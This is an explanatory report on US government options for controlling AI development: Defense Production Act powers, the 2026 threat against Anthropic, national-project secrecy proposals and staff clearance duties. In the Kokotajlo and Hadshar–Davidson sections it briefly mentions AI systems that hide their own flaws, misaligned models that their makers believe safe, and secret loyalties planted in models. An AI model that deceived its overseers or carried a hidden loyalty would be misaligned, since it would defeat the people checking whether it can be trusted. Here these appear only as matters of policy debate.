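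His main argument is that powerful people would defend a company they owned shares in, and that rivals with a stake in its success would have less reason to race. He also disputes the assumption that public ownership is fairer. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so a US government project would exclude almost everyone even if it remained fully democratic at home. He estimates inequality at about 0.96 for a nationalized American project and 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything).

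That comparison is better evidence about profits than about power, because shareholders' votes need not match the size of their stakes. In one of Bostrom's examples, certain shares carry 1,000 votes each and could go to the company's founders, who might then control AGI while owning a modest part of the company. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely.

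Bostrom's plan is also hard to combine with classified work. Researchers would remain company employees, but he would let the government vet technical staff to prevent espionage. American rules require contractors with access to classified information to limit the influence of foreign owners, so a company doing classified work would probably have to hide it from many of the shareholders his plan envisions.

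## How the Defense Production Act could be used

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Ackerman wants to use to nationalize the AI companies, no longer lets the president seize them. The U.S. Congress passed the act in 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, and Title II let the president requisition private property. Congress allowed that title to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, and the U.S. Code records its formal repeal in 2009. A provision of the 1948 draft law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but Congress wrote it for physical goods, and it would be a poor fit for a company that sells access to a model.

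Titles I, III and VII of the DPA remain in force. A president could use them to direct much of what an AI company does, or to deprive it of chips, without taking any of its owners' shares.

### Rated orders and allocation

Title I lets the president give government orders priority. An agency puts a priority rating on a contract, and the supplier must accept this "rated order" and fill it before its ordinary business. The usual rating is DO. The Pentagon's leaders reserve the higher rating, DX, for a short list of their most urgent programs, so the U.S.-China commission's proposed DX rating for AI would have greatly broadened the category. A supplier that needs parts to fill a rated order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order for one data center could also bind the makers of its chips and transformers.

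Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes this power to put government orders first as the part of the law that agencies use regularly, including for software and IT services. The government still pays for these rated orders, and the U.S. Code forbids suppliers to charge more for them than for comparable ordinary orders or to set different terms.

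A company can refuse some rated orders. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, it may turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. It may also refuse an order for something it makes or acquires only for its own use, provided it has sold none of it for two years. An AI lab that owned its chips and never rented them out might therefore be able to keep them, but a cloud company could not, because its business is renting out chips.

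Title I also gives the president a broader power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions they consider necessary. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used this power since. The main exception was the coronavirus pandemic, when two administrations redirected medical supplies.

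These powers can be used only for national defense, but Congress has defined that term to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. To control how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must also find that it is "scarce and critical" and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without serious disruption. Because the president decides whether these conditions are met, they restrain a determined administration less than a careful one. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a House bill, H.R. 7688, that would allow Title I orders only during a declared emergency or disaster. The bill would also limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

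### Three orders for the same chips

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 AI chips that become free on January 1. A private AI lab has already signed an ordinary contract for 70,000 of them. The Energy Department then places a DO-rated order for 40,000, and the Pentagon places a DX-rated order for 50,000. Together, the three customers want 160,000 chips starting on the same day.

| Customer | Chips ordered | Chips received, first come, first served | Chips received under the ratings |
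|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab (ordinary order, signed first) | 70,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| Energy Department (DO, signed second) | 40,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Pentagon (DX, signed last) | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

The lab had planned to train a model for 90 days on 70,000 chips. On 10,000 chips, the same training run would take 630 days, even if the work divided perfectly among them. If the Pentagon raised its order to 80,000 chips, the Energy Department would get the remaining 20,000 and the lab would get none.

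Allocation could restrict private training further, even if no agency placed an order. The Commerce Department's rules let it tell a company to set capacity aside for rated orders that have not yet arrived, or cap the amount available for a particular use. A cap of 5,000 chips on any private training run would stretch the lab's 90-day training run to 1,260 days, or about three and a half years. If the same cap applied at every large cloud company, labs without their own data centers could no longer train the most advanced models.

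In this example, the cloud company would still own its chips and earn its normal price on the rated orders, so the government would not have seized anything. The lab would have lost its training run, but it would probably have no claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate cheaply until the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for 1918. The Supreme Court denied the buyer compensation, reasoning that the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract.

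The lab couldn't easily sue the cloud company either. Title VII protects anyone who complies with a DPA order from liability for the consequences, even if a court later finds the order invalid. It doesn't require the government to cover a supplier's losses, though. Chemical companies that had made Agent Orange under DPA orders settled with Vietnam veterans and then asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court refused in *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), because Congress had given suppliers only a defense in court. That defense would usually be enough to protect the cloud company from the lab's lawsuit, and obeying a doubtful order would be safer than challenging it.

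An official could abuse this power to punish a lab that had angered the president. The order would carry only a standard statement certifying it for national defense use, so the cloud company's staff might never learn the real purpose. But they might notice the Pentagon's 50,000 chips sitting idle. That would be useful evidence, because the Commerce Department's rules forbid agencies and contractors to use rated orders to get more than they need.

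### Purchases, loans and shares

Title III lets the government expand an industry by lending money, guaranteeing private loans, buying products or committing to buy them later. This support helps a company finance a factory before it has other customers. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included about $30.4 billion for DPA activities.

Most current projects concern energy and minerals, but some of this money could support data centers because advanced AI needs a lot of electricity. In Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), Kelly Livingston and Peter Cohn report that Congress created a $1 billion fund in 2025 with no instructions in the statute about which projects to choose. The Energy Department has offered up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and up to $425 million for 13 coal plants. Republican House members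 facing competitive races appeared with cabinet secretaries to announce two of the recent awards. Because Congress gave so few instructions, it would be hard to report partisan favoritism as a broken rule.

The government has also used Title III to buy part of a company. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which would make the Pentagon its largest shareholder. The company told securities regulators that the purchase relied on Title III, although the law doesn't explicitly mention buying shares. A president who wanted a stake in an AI company might try the same approach with a willing seller. H.R. 7688 would forbid DPA purchases that brought the government's holding to 15 percent or more.

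Congress normally has to approve Title III purchases above $50 million. The president can waive that requirement in a national emergency or to prevent a serious shortage, and President Trump did so for several energy programs in April 2026. The bill would abolish both the waiver and the approval requirement, so Congress would only receive notice of purchases above $100 million.

### Information and voluntary agreements

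Title VII lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order requiring developers of the largest AI models to report on their training runs, their protection of model weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order would have given officials more information about dangerous models without letting them decide what a company built or whom it served. Some Republicans still condemned it as overreach, and President Trump later rescinded it.

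Officials must usually keep information collected under the act confidential, and those who don't can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. H.R. 7688 would raise both this fine and the fine for withholding information to $100,000. The confidentiality rule mainly protects companies' trade secrets. It is separate from classification, so no one needs a clearance to read a report. The president can also release the information if keeping it secret would harm national defense.

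The same title lets competitors make agreements to work together under government supervision without the usual antitrust risk. Pentagon official Michael Cadenazzi said such agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). AI labs could use one to pool scarce chips, or to coordinate a pause in research that an agency considered dangerous, like the pause in cryptography work that the NSA requested.

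Voluntary agreements have stronger outside checks than the other DPA powers. Representatives of the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission take part in the meetings where companies develop them, and officials must keep a transcript. The sponsoring agency can close the meetings to the public when it expects discussion of secrets. Even then, at least two agencies outside the Pentagon would know what the companies had agreed to do, and investigators could examine the transcript if an employee suspected that the agreement served another purpose.

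### The February 2026 threat to Anthropic

Hegseth made his DPA threat on February 24, 2026, at a meeting with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wanted the company to drop its contractual limits on how the military could use Claude. Rozenshtein wrote the next day that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, a far more coercive power than the one Biden used for his reporting rules.

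Rozenshtein argued that the legality of a DPA order would depend on what it demanded. The government could clearly demand priority access to the version of Claude that Anthropic already sold. At the other extreme, it might order Anthropic to retrain the model so that it no longer refused certain military or surveillance tasks. A retrained model looks like a new product, and Baker doubts that Congress gave presidents the power to demand products a company doesn't ordinarily supply. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have interpreted the law more broadly.

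The government could argue that the Act's text allows forced retraining, because the services it covers include developing critical technology. Courts might still resist that argument. The Supreme Court has become skeptical of presidents who find vast powers in ambiguous laws, and it used that reasoning to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein also compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The comparison is imperfect, because the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, while the Act explicitly allows some compulsion. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining would violate the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects, but the courts haven't settled whether training a model counts as speech.

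Hegseth apparently wanted something between these extremes, the same model under a different contract. The government could argue that deleting a few terms leaves the product unchanged, and that the allocation power explicitly lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favors the government.

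The rule against discriminating between customers helps Anthropic somewhat. It prevents a supplier from offering the government worse terms than comparable buyers get, but it doesn't entitle the government to better ones. If Anthropic imposed the same limits on everyone, it could argue that the Pentagon wanted special treatment. The regulations also let a company refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, although the Commerce Department could override that exception. A court would therefore have had to decide how far the allocation power reaches.

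No court ruled on this use of the DPA, because the administration never issued an order. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms despite the threat, and the administration blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk instead. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the terms. Rozenshtein had pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because blacklisting implied that Claude was a danger to the military and a DPA order implied that it was too important to do without. He had also suggested that the legal uncertainty might be useful to Hegseth, who needed only a credible threat.

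### What an order would mean for staff

A rated order doesn't classify anything. The DPA gives the government no power to create official secrets and doesn't require a supplier's employees to hold clearances. If the Pentagon rented the 50,000 chips for unclassified work, the cloud company's engineers would have the same secrecy duties as before, which come mainly from their employment contracts. The confidentiality rule in Title VII wouldn't change this much. It covers information that the government collects under the Act, so an official who leaked a company's report could break it. An engineer who described work she knew from her own job probably wouldn't break it, even if her employer had reported the same facts to the government.

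A DPA order binds the company, which has to find people to do the work. An engineer would not violate the DPA merely by resigning to avoid retraining a model. But anyone who willfully violates a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, so an executive who told the company to ignore one could be prosecuted, and an employee who secretly sabotaged the work might be too. Under Title VII, officials can also question individuals under oath about how a company carried out an order.

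The government would impose official secrecy through the underlying contract. Suppose the Pentagon decides to use its 50,000 chips to train a model on classified intelligence. It attaches a document to the contract specifying which information is classified and at what level. The cloud company then needs a facility clearance, an official finding that the government can trust the company with secrets. To get one, it must disclose any foreign ownership, have its key executives vetted, and sign an agreement to follow federal security rules and accept inspections. The engineers it chooses for the project also need clearances. Officials can then classify what the engineers produce.

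Large cloud companies that already do secret work have most of what classified work requires, so they could change quickly. It is less clear that the DPA could force a company without a facility clearance to accept a classified contract. The company could argue that secure government work is a service it doesn't supply, the same dispute Baker raises about products. An individual engineer has a stronger right to refuse, since investigators need her consent for a background check. Her employer could still move her to another project or dismiss her, leaving a team of people willing to accept the secrecy.

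The DPA does not protect employees who report misuse. It names no inspector general to receive complaints and does not forbid retaliation. Its liability shield covers compliance with an order, so it would not cover telling a congressional committee that the order was corrupt. A company can ask the Commerce Department for relief from an order that causes exceptional hardship, but the department also runs the system, and the company must obey the order while it waits for a decision.

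Staff who reported abuse would have to look to other laws for protection, and their protection could depend on which DPA power the government had used. A rated order creates or accompanies a government contract, so federal protections for contractors' employees would probably cover an engineer who noticed 50,000 idle chips and reported a suspected abuse of that contract. An instruction to set chips aside, or to limit private training runs, might involve no government contract, so an engineer who reported the same abuse could have weaker protection. Employees of the lab that lost its chips would have no official secrets to keep, so they could complain to Congress or the press more freely, but they wouldn't know what the Pentagon was doing with the chips.

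Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, note that departments across the government can use the DPA. An engineer worried about her work under a DPA order might therefore need the inspector general at the Pentagon, Energy or Commerce. In Congress, the committees that oversee banking and finance are responsible for the Act. An interagency committee reports to them each year, but since 2014 it has had to cover only Title I. H.R. 7688 would require the interagency committee to maintain a dashboard listing every DPA action by every agency. If unclassified orders appeared there, the engineer could at least check whether the government had disclosed the one she was working on.

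### An authority about to expire

Most of the DPA is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Congress has always given the law an end date and has renewed it at least 53 times. In the autumn of 2025, Congress missed the deadline and the main powers lapsed for several weeks before it revived them until January 30, 2026. The annual defense policy act extended them to September 30. According to the Congressional Record (2026), a single sentence in a temporary spending bill then replaced that date with December 11. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. President Trump signed it on September 2.

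As of December 7, Congress had not agreed on what to do next. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Senate leaders were preparing a large package that might include this year's defense policy bill, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. Either could carry another extension. H.R. 7688 is a less likely solution in the time left. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

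A lapse would weaken the DPA but leave parts of it in force. The law firm Haynes Boone concluded in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that during the 2025 lapse agencies could not sign new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, but could arguably keep placing rated orders under certain contracts that already had a rating. A few sections never expire, including the liability shield and the rules for voluntary agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A lapse would change little for engineers on a classified contract, because their secrecy duties don't depend on the DPA.

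## The secrecy that detailed plans ask for, and the case against it

The Defense Production Act cannot make AI research secret, but the two most detailed arguments for a national project depend on secrecy. Aschenbrenner made one in 2024 in two chapters of *Situational Awareness*, *lock down the labs*, which covers security, and the chapter on the government project. Gladstone AI published the other in April 2025, after interviewing more than 100 people over a year, including AI researchers, intelligence officers, special forces veterans, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. Most of the people quoted in Gladstone's report are anonymous, and Gladstone blacked out many passages, so readers cannot check much of its evidence.

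### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Aschenbrenner wants to protect a model's weights and its "algorithmic secrets", the research discoveries that make training cheaper or more effective. In the scenario that worries him most, China steals a model that can do AI research by itself, runs many copies and erases the American lead. The United States would then lose the time it needed to make its own systems safe. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for that work, but one or two months would leave none.

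He considers protecting the discoveries even more urgent, because the labs are making them now. He estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold each year, or about 10-fold over two years and 100-fold over four. He guesses that American export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold, so a year of leaked discoveries would cancel the effect of the controls.

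Gladstone's investigators heard something similar from current and former lab researchers, who generally believed that one idea could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. *America's Superintelligence Project* gives a hypothetical example in which a rival trains a $10 billion model for $1 billion. A researcher could carry the idea out in their head, without copying a file or breaking into a building. Both plans therefore try to control people as well as computers.

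Gladstone's public evidence for the tenfold figure is DeepSeek-V3, a model that Gladstone credits with a gain of more than tenfold from three simple techniques. This supports the claim that ideas that can be stated briefly can be worth a lot of money. But the gain took three ideas, and a Chinese company implemented and published them. American secrecy can delay a rival that depends on stolen ideas, but it can't prevent the rival's engineers from developing good ideas themselves.

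Aschenbrenner thinks such secrets can be protected because only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. People told him that an hour's conversation could give away a trading firm's whole advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. They do so without government clearances, although they also don't face the full effort of a hostile state. To assess that threat, Aschenbrenner relies on an unnamed security expert, who believed China could probably steal AGI weights from even the best-protected company if it made this its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 percent.

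### What staff would have to accept

Aschenbrenner expects a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location and work in a SCIF, a facility built for handling the most sensitive secrets. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes SCIFs as places with thick concrete walls and armed guards, where phones, cameras and even fitness trackers are banned from whole zones and few people can enter more than one working area. An AGI project would probably need more than most SCIFs offer, including its own servers with no outside connection. Aschenbrenner wants the same isolation for every data center that runs the model, since each would hold a copy of the weights. He would also require several people to approve any code before it ran.

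He would also subject staff to integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He doesn't explain the last phrase, which could mean anything from a ban on joining foreign labs to limits on travel or resignation. This restriction may matter most to someone who objects to the work, because resigning is the simplest way to stop taking part.

Gladstone is more specific about the monitoring. To vet people, the project would ask detailed questions about where their relatives live and where they have traveled, and check every answer against other records. It would then keep watching its staff and their communications, and could make them hand over their personal phones and laptops for review. Gladstone admits that these measures violate privacy, slow research and frustrate researchers, but regards them as basic for any government project that might produce weapons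 of mass destruction.

The questions about relatives reflect the concerns of intelligence officers, who told Gladstone that the Chinese government pressures researchers, including some American citizens, through family members in China. But a senior researcher at a leading lab estimated that well over half of the researchers at such labs were born abroad, so a project that turned away everyone with foreign ties would lose many of the people it needed. Gladstone would therefore expand an existing program that helps the national laboratories hire foreigners. It also expects constitutional obstacles to some of its other measures.

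Gladstone also proposes a new clearance process. Officials told its investigators that the current process is too slow and ignores useful data, such as the advertising identifiers on people's phones. Private firms could do the checks, and an executive order could give their findings official weight. The same order would let labs dismiss people based on these checks without facing wrongful termination lawsuits. That power would be dangerous in the hands of a manager who wants to get rid of a critic, and the whistleblower protections that Gladstone also proposes would have to prevent such misuse.

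Gladstone would build the project's sites far from cities, partly because eavesdroppers can hide their equipment among ordinary urban activity, and partly to keep details out of local government records and away from freedom of information requests. A security officer would see such records and requests as real leaks, but reporters and residents use them to find out what a government is building. The project would also include an offensive team working against rival countries' AI projects from the first day, so researchers might contribute to covert operations that they weren't allowed to know about.

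All this would slow the work. Aschenbrenner answers that a 10 percent slowdown might ruin a company racing its competitors, but that the country would still do better at 90 percent speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with everything stolen. But his 10 percent is an illustration, and the real figure could be much higher. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop a state would slow safety research "a lot", along with everything else. If so, the lockdown would use up some of the extra time it was meant to provide.

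Labs may also be able to reach this level of security without a government project. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to give American labs the option of "security level 5" within three years. Security level 5 is RAND's standard for resisting top-priority attacks by the most capable states. A former Israeli cyber operative told Gladstone that reaching it would be "really hard". If the group succeeds, Aschenbrenner will lose one of his best arguments for putting the state in charge.

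### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, used to think openness about AGI would be bad for humanity because it would intensify the race. By 2025 he had changed his mind, as he explained in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He wrote mainly about companies that bring the White House into a secret project, but most of his argument also applies to a project the government leads from the start.

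Kokotajlo predicts that only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of leaders would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would consult few outside experts, since each one might leak. He is especially worried about flaws that cause a system to hide them, because a single such flaw could be catastrophic in a system more capable than the people checking it.

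Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project physicists who feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, did some calculations and concluded that it was safe. That small, secret group was right, but he argues that an AGI project would face such questions with fewer calculations and more speculation. Closed groups can still make mistakes even when they have good physics to rely on. In 1954 American weapons designers misjudged a reaction in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which exploded with about two and a half times the expected force.

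Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result of secrecy is a misaligned AGI that its makers believe is safe. The rough odds in his footnotes are less lopsided than this suggests, since they appear to give full alignment a 35 percent chance. But they add up to only 95 percent and include a category he never defines, so they are little more than a rough indication of how worried he is.

He next claims that the president would help conceal the project. Suppose a company's leaders want to use AGI to gain power for themselves. If they hide the project from the White House, an employee can report them there, and the president may shut it down. If they instead tell the president about a dangerous technology and ask for help keeping it from China, the president's first thought about an employee who reports them will be "Traitor!" The White House could then help suppress or discredit the report.

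This is a believable account of incentives, and it applies equally if the leaders sincerely thought they were protecting the country. The claim that nobody else could step in is weaker. Congress can cut off money and courts can rule against the executive branch, though neither can do much about a project it doesn't know exists. A new president might also be glad to expose what the last one did. Aschenbrenner, who trusts elected government more than company boards, would probably call the president's involvement an advantage. He also expects Congress to be involved and suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials.

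A mild version of shared secrecy appeared in 2026. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, and that lawmakers had attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that by October the administration still hadn't published its framework for approving models. It was unclear which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. None of this shows that anyone was hiding misconduct, and the lawmakers evidently knew enough to criticize the strategy.

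### Congress, Stalin and a graphite measurement

Finally, Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would keep information from the American public but not from China. He notes that Stalin was better informed about the Manhattan Project than Congress was.

The comparison mostly holds. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before anyone had tested it. Nearly all members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it would buy, although officials briefed a handful of House and Senate leaders in 1944. Aschenbrenner slightly overstates the secrecy when he writes that even the vice president didn't know. Harry Truman knew almost nothing as vice president, but Henry Wallace, who held the office until January 1945, had belonged to the small group that set early atomic policy.

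Even with Stalin's spies, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, and it didn't test a weapon until 1949. A spy who copied the weights of a finished AI model would have nearly the whole product, and a country with enough chips could use it at once. The history therefore supports Kokotajlo's claim that a rival will learn what a secret project is doing, while the difference between stealing bomb secrets and stealing weights supports Aschenbrenner's demand for tight security around the model.

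Gladstone concedes much of this. Everyone its investigators asked agreed that the project's electricity use would reveal it to China. The investigators also advise assuming that China already has every algorithmic secret that American labs held in 2025. They still favor secrecy because the labs will make more discoveries, and past leaks don't justify leaking those too.

Aschenbrenner cites a historical case in which secrecy seems to have worked. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough to sustain a chain reaction, and the physicist Leo Szilard's circle persuaded him not to publish. Early the next year the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it was unsuitable. No published result contradicted him, so the German project turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed it.

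That conclusion is too strong. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, soon worked out that impurities were the problem, and the army decided that pure enough graphite would cost too much. Heavy water also works in reactors. By 1942 the German army no longer expected a bomb in time to affect the war, and it had never committed resources to building one on anything like the American scale. Fermi's silence probably deprived the Germans of a useful check, but it is unlikely to have decided the outcome. It was also far milder than the secrecy Aschenbrenner wants for AGI. Fermi reluctantly agreed to withhold one measurement, which didn't require moving him to a guarded site or searching his belongings.

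### One project or several

Secrecy and centralization are different choices. Several companies could each keep their work secret, and a single national project could publish much of its own. The number of projects still affects who can notice a problem. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, discusses this effect among other topics.

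A single project would remove the race between Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow that race and because competition has some good effects, such as giving companies a reason to examine each other's systems. Pooling the West's computers might lengthen its lead over China and leave more time for caution. But China might pool its own in response, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. And a government that had created the project to win might find it politically hard to pause.

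A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect centralization to help more against weaker thieves than against China. This counts against the proposals of Aschenbrenner and Gladstone, who both want a national project mainly because of China.

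Hadshar and Davidson argue against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. With no rival projects, fewer independent experts could discover that someone had planted a secret loyalty in a model. The project would also be closer to the government, which would leave fewer separate institutions able to resist an abuse. A government could write checks and balances into the design, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring them. The same question applies to the seven safety features that Hastings-Woodhouse has since proposed for a centralized project.

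They call centralization "probably net bad" but stress their uncertainty. They could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure, or if regulation fails to restrain competing companies. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Someone who thought the risk was 50 percent might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a slower race. They are more confident that having a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They suggest, for example, a central project that only does the initial training and safety tests, then shares models slightly behind its best with companies that adapt and sell them.

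Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* and found that by May 2026 the labs had not merged and Congress had not provided the trillions that Aschenbrenner expected. The prediction hasn't failed yet, because he gave the government until 2027 or 2028.

### The trouble with the nuclear comparison

Both sides of this argument often refer to the Manhattan Project, as do officials. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons thinks such comparisons are misdirecting policy. She accepts the analogy's warning about concentrated power, which she extends to chief executives who decide to release a model, but finds it less useful for understanding how the harm happens. A nuclear weapon does its damage when a leader launches it, while a released AI model can do harm later, through malicious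 users.

The government never needed to put atomic bombs into general use, so it could lock them away and still get what it wanted from them. An AI model is most valuable when many people and agencies use it, and each new user might steal it, misuse it, or notice someone else doing so.

Gladstone would borrow from the nuclear chain of command, which it sees as a careful balance between security, speed and democratic accountability. But its investigators also describe a serious obstacle, which is that the operator of an AI model can type any request. The people who operate nuclear weapons have very few choices, chiefly where to aim and whether to launch, and codes and keys can control those. With an AI model, keys could confirm that two authorized people had approved a request, but not that the request was lawful.

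The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comfort people take from comparing AI to the nuclear arms race. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he writes that the arms race "was managed", so anyone who invokes it has implicitly chosen a precedent that ended well. In a shorter version for Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, he adds that AI grew out of private companies' search engines and advertising algorithms, whereas the bomb came from a wartime state project. AI's commercial origins don't rule out a government takeover, but they make secrecy harder to impose, because thousands of people already know how the existing systems work.

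### Publishing some of it

Kokotajlo's compromise would keep the weights out of dangerous hands while telling the public what the newest systems can do and why their makers think they are safe. Methods could stay secret too, except where the safety argument depends on them. Once its models passed a certain level, a developer would post its best internal test scores. It would publish a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the system is acceptably safe, and invite comments. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models the developer was using internally. Employees could criticize the safety case in public without asking permission, which would be hard to reconcile with the government's usual rules for people who hold secrets.

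Aschenbrenner could reply that safety arguments can't be kept separate from methods. Outsiders may be unable to judge whether a model is deceptive without knowing how its developers trained it. Even from a test score, a rival can learn that some approach works and is worth looking for, and Szilard wanted physicists to hide their early fission results for a similar reason. Giving 10,000 researchers access is the easiest part to criticize, because US agencies have already accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and some of those researchers' accounts would be obvious targets.

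Kokotajlo accepts that openness would let some bad actors learn things sooner. He thinks project leaders will exaggerate this harm, because China will get most of the information by spying and a safety argument does little to help anyone build faster. He also expects openness to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking the systems. His argument is convincing for test scores and fairly good for safety cases, but weaker for model access. Limiting that access to a smaller group of vetted researchers would lose some of the extra scrutiny but make theft much less likely.

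Gladstone's position is closer to this compromise than its demands for surveillance suggest. Gladstone wants the United States to commit publicly to democratic oversight, partly because allies would then trust the American project more than a Chinese one. But it would also keep the information behind major decisions within a small group, even though those are the decisions outsiders would most need to see.

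Partial openness would do more to expose an unsafe model than a misused one. Published scores might show that a model could search millions of private messages, but not that an official had ordered it to. Kokotajlo would also let the public follow the leaders' main decisions, including which uses they allow, but the public couldn't tell from a published rule that somebody was secretly breaking it. The order would still be secret, but an engineer who saw it would be in a somewhat better position than under full secrecy, because members of Congress who already knew what the model could do might ask about such searches before she told them anything.

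## The secrecy duties staff would take on

The restrictions that Aschenbrenner and Gladstone want would add to the duties that everyone doing classified work already has. Suppose a researcher at a private AI lab agrees to join a classified project that the Pentagon runs through a contract with her company. She keeps the same employer and perhaps the same manager. Over the next few months she signs several documents, some of which will bind her for life.

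### From a private lab to a compartment

An AI lab employee already has a confidentiality agreement with her company that covers things like training methods and unreleased models. If she breaks it, the company can fire her or sue her. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports a former researcher's claim that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking, after he had criticized its security in an internal memo. But these secrets belong to the company, and its executives can publish them or release her from the agreement whenever they like.

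The government first vets staff who need a clearance. They fill in a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use, much of it going back seven or ten years. A deliberate lie on the form is a federal crime. For Top Secret access, investigators also interview them and people who know them. Officials then weigh the results under 13 guidelines, on matters such as foreign influence and money troubles. Automated checks of employees' records continue for as long as they hold the clearance.

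Before seeing anything classified, staff need a clearance, a need-to-know and a signed Standard Form 312, according to the government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* reports that nearly 5 million cleared people had to sign the form in 2013. Staying on a company's payroll doesn't exempt staff, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lets agencies require contractors to use the government's forms.

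Judge Niemeyer (2021), in *Edgar v. Haines*, quotes the form's central promise to "never divulge classified information to anyone" without checking that the recipient is authorized or getting written permission. The promise covers what signers hear in conversation as well as marked documents. If they aren't sure whether something is classified, they must ask an official before repeating it. They also agree to hand over any money they earn from an unauthorized disclosure. The agreement has no end date, although an official can release them from it in writing.

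If the project trains its model on intercepted messages, staff working on it will need access to sensitive compartmented information, the category for secrets that come from intelligence sources and methods, and will have to sign Form 4414. Like Standard Form 312, it includes a promise never to divulge secrets. Unlike that form, it also requires them, for life, to submit "any writing or other preparation in any form, including a work of fiction" to the agency that gave them access if the work contains sensitive compartmented information or describes activities related to it.

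A special access program, like the one for grid attacks described earlier, has its own secrecy agreement. The Pentagon's version also requires staff to maintain secrecy for life and submit their writing for review, and some programs require a polygraph test.

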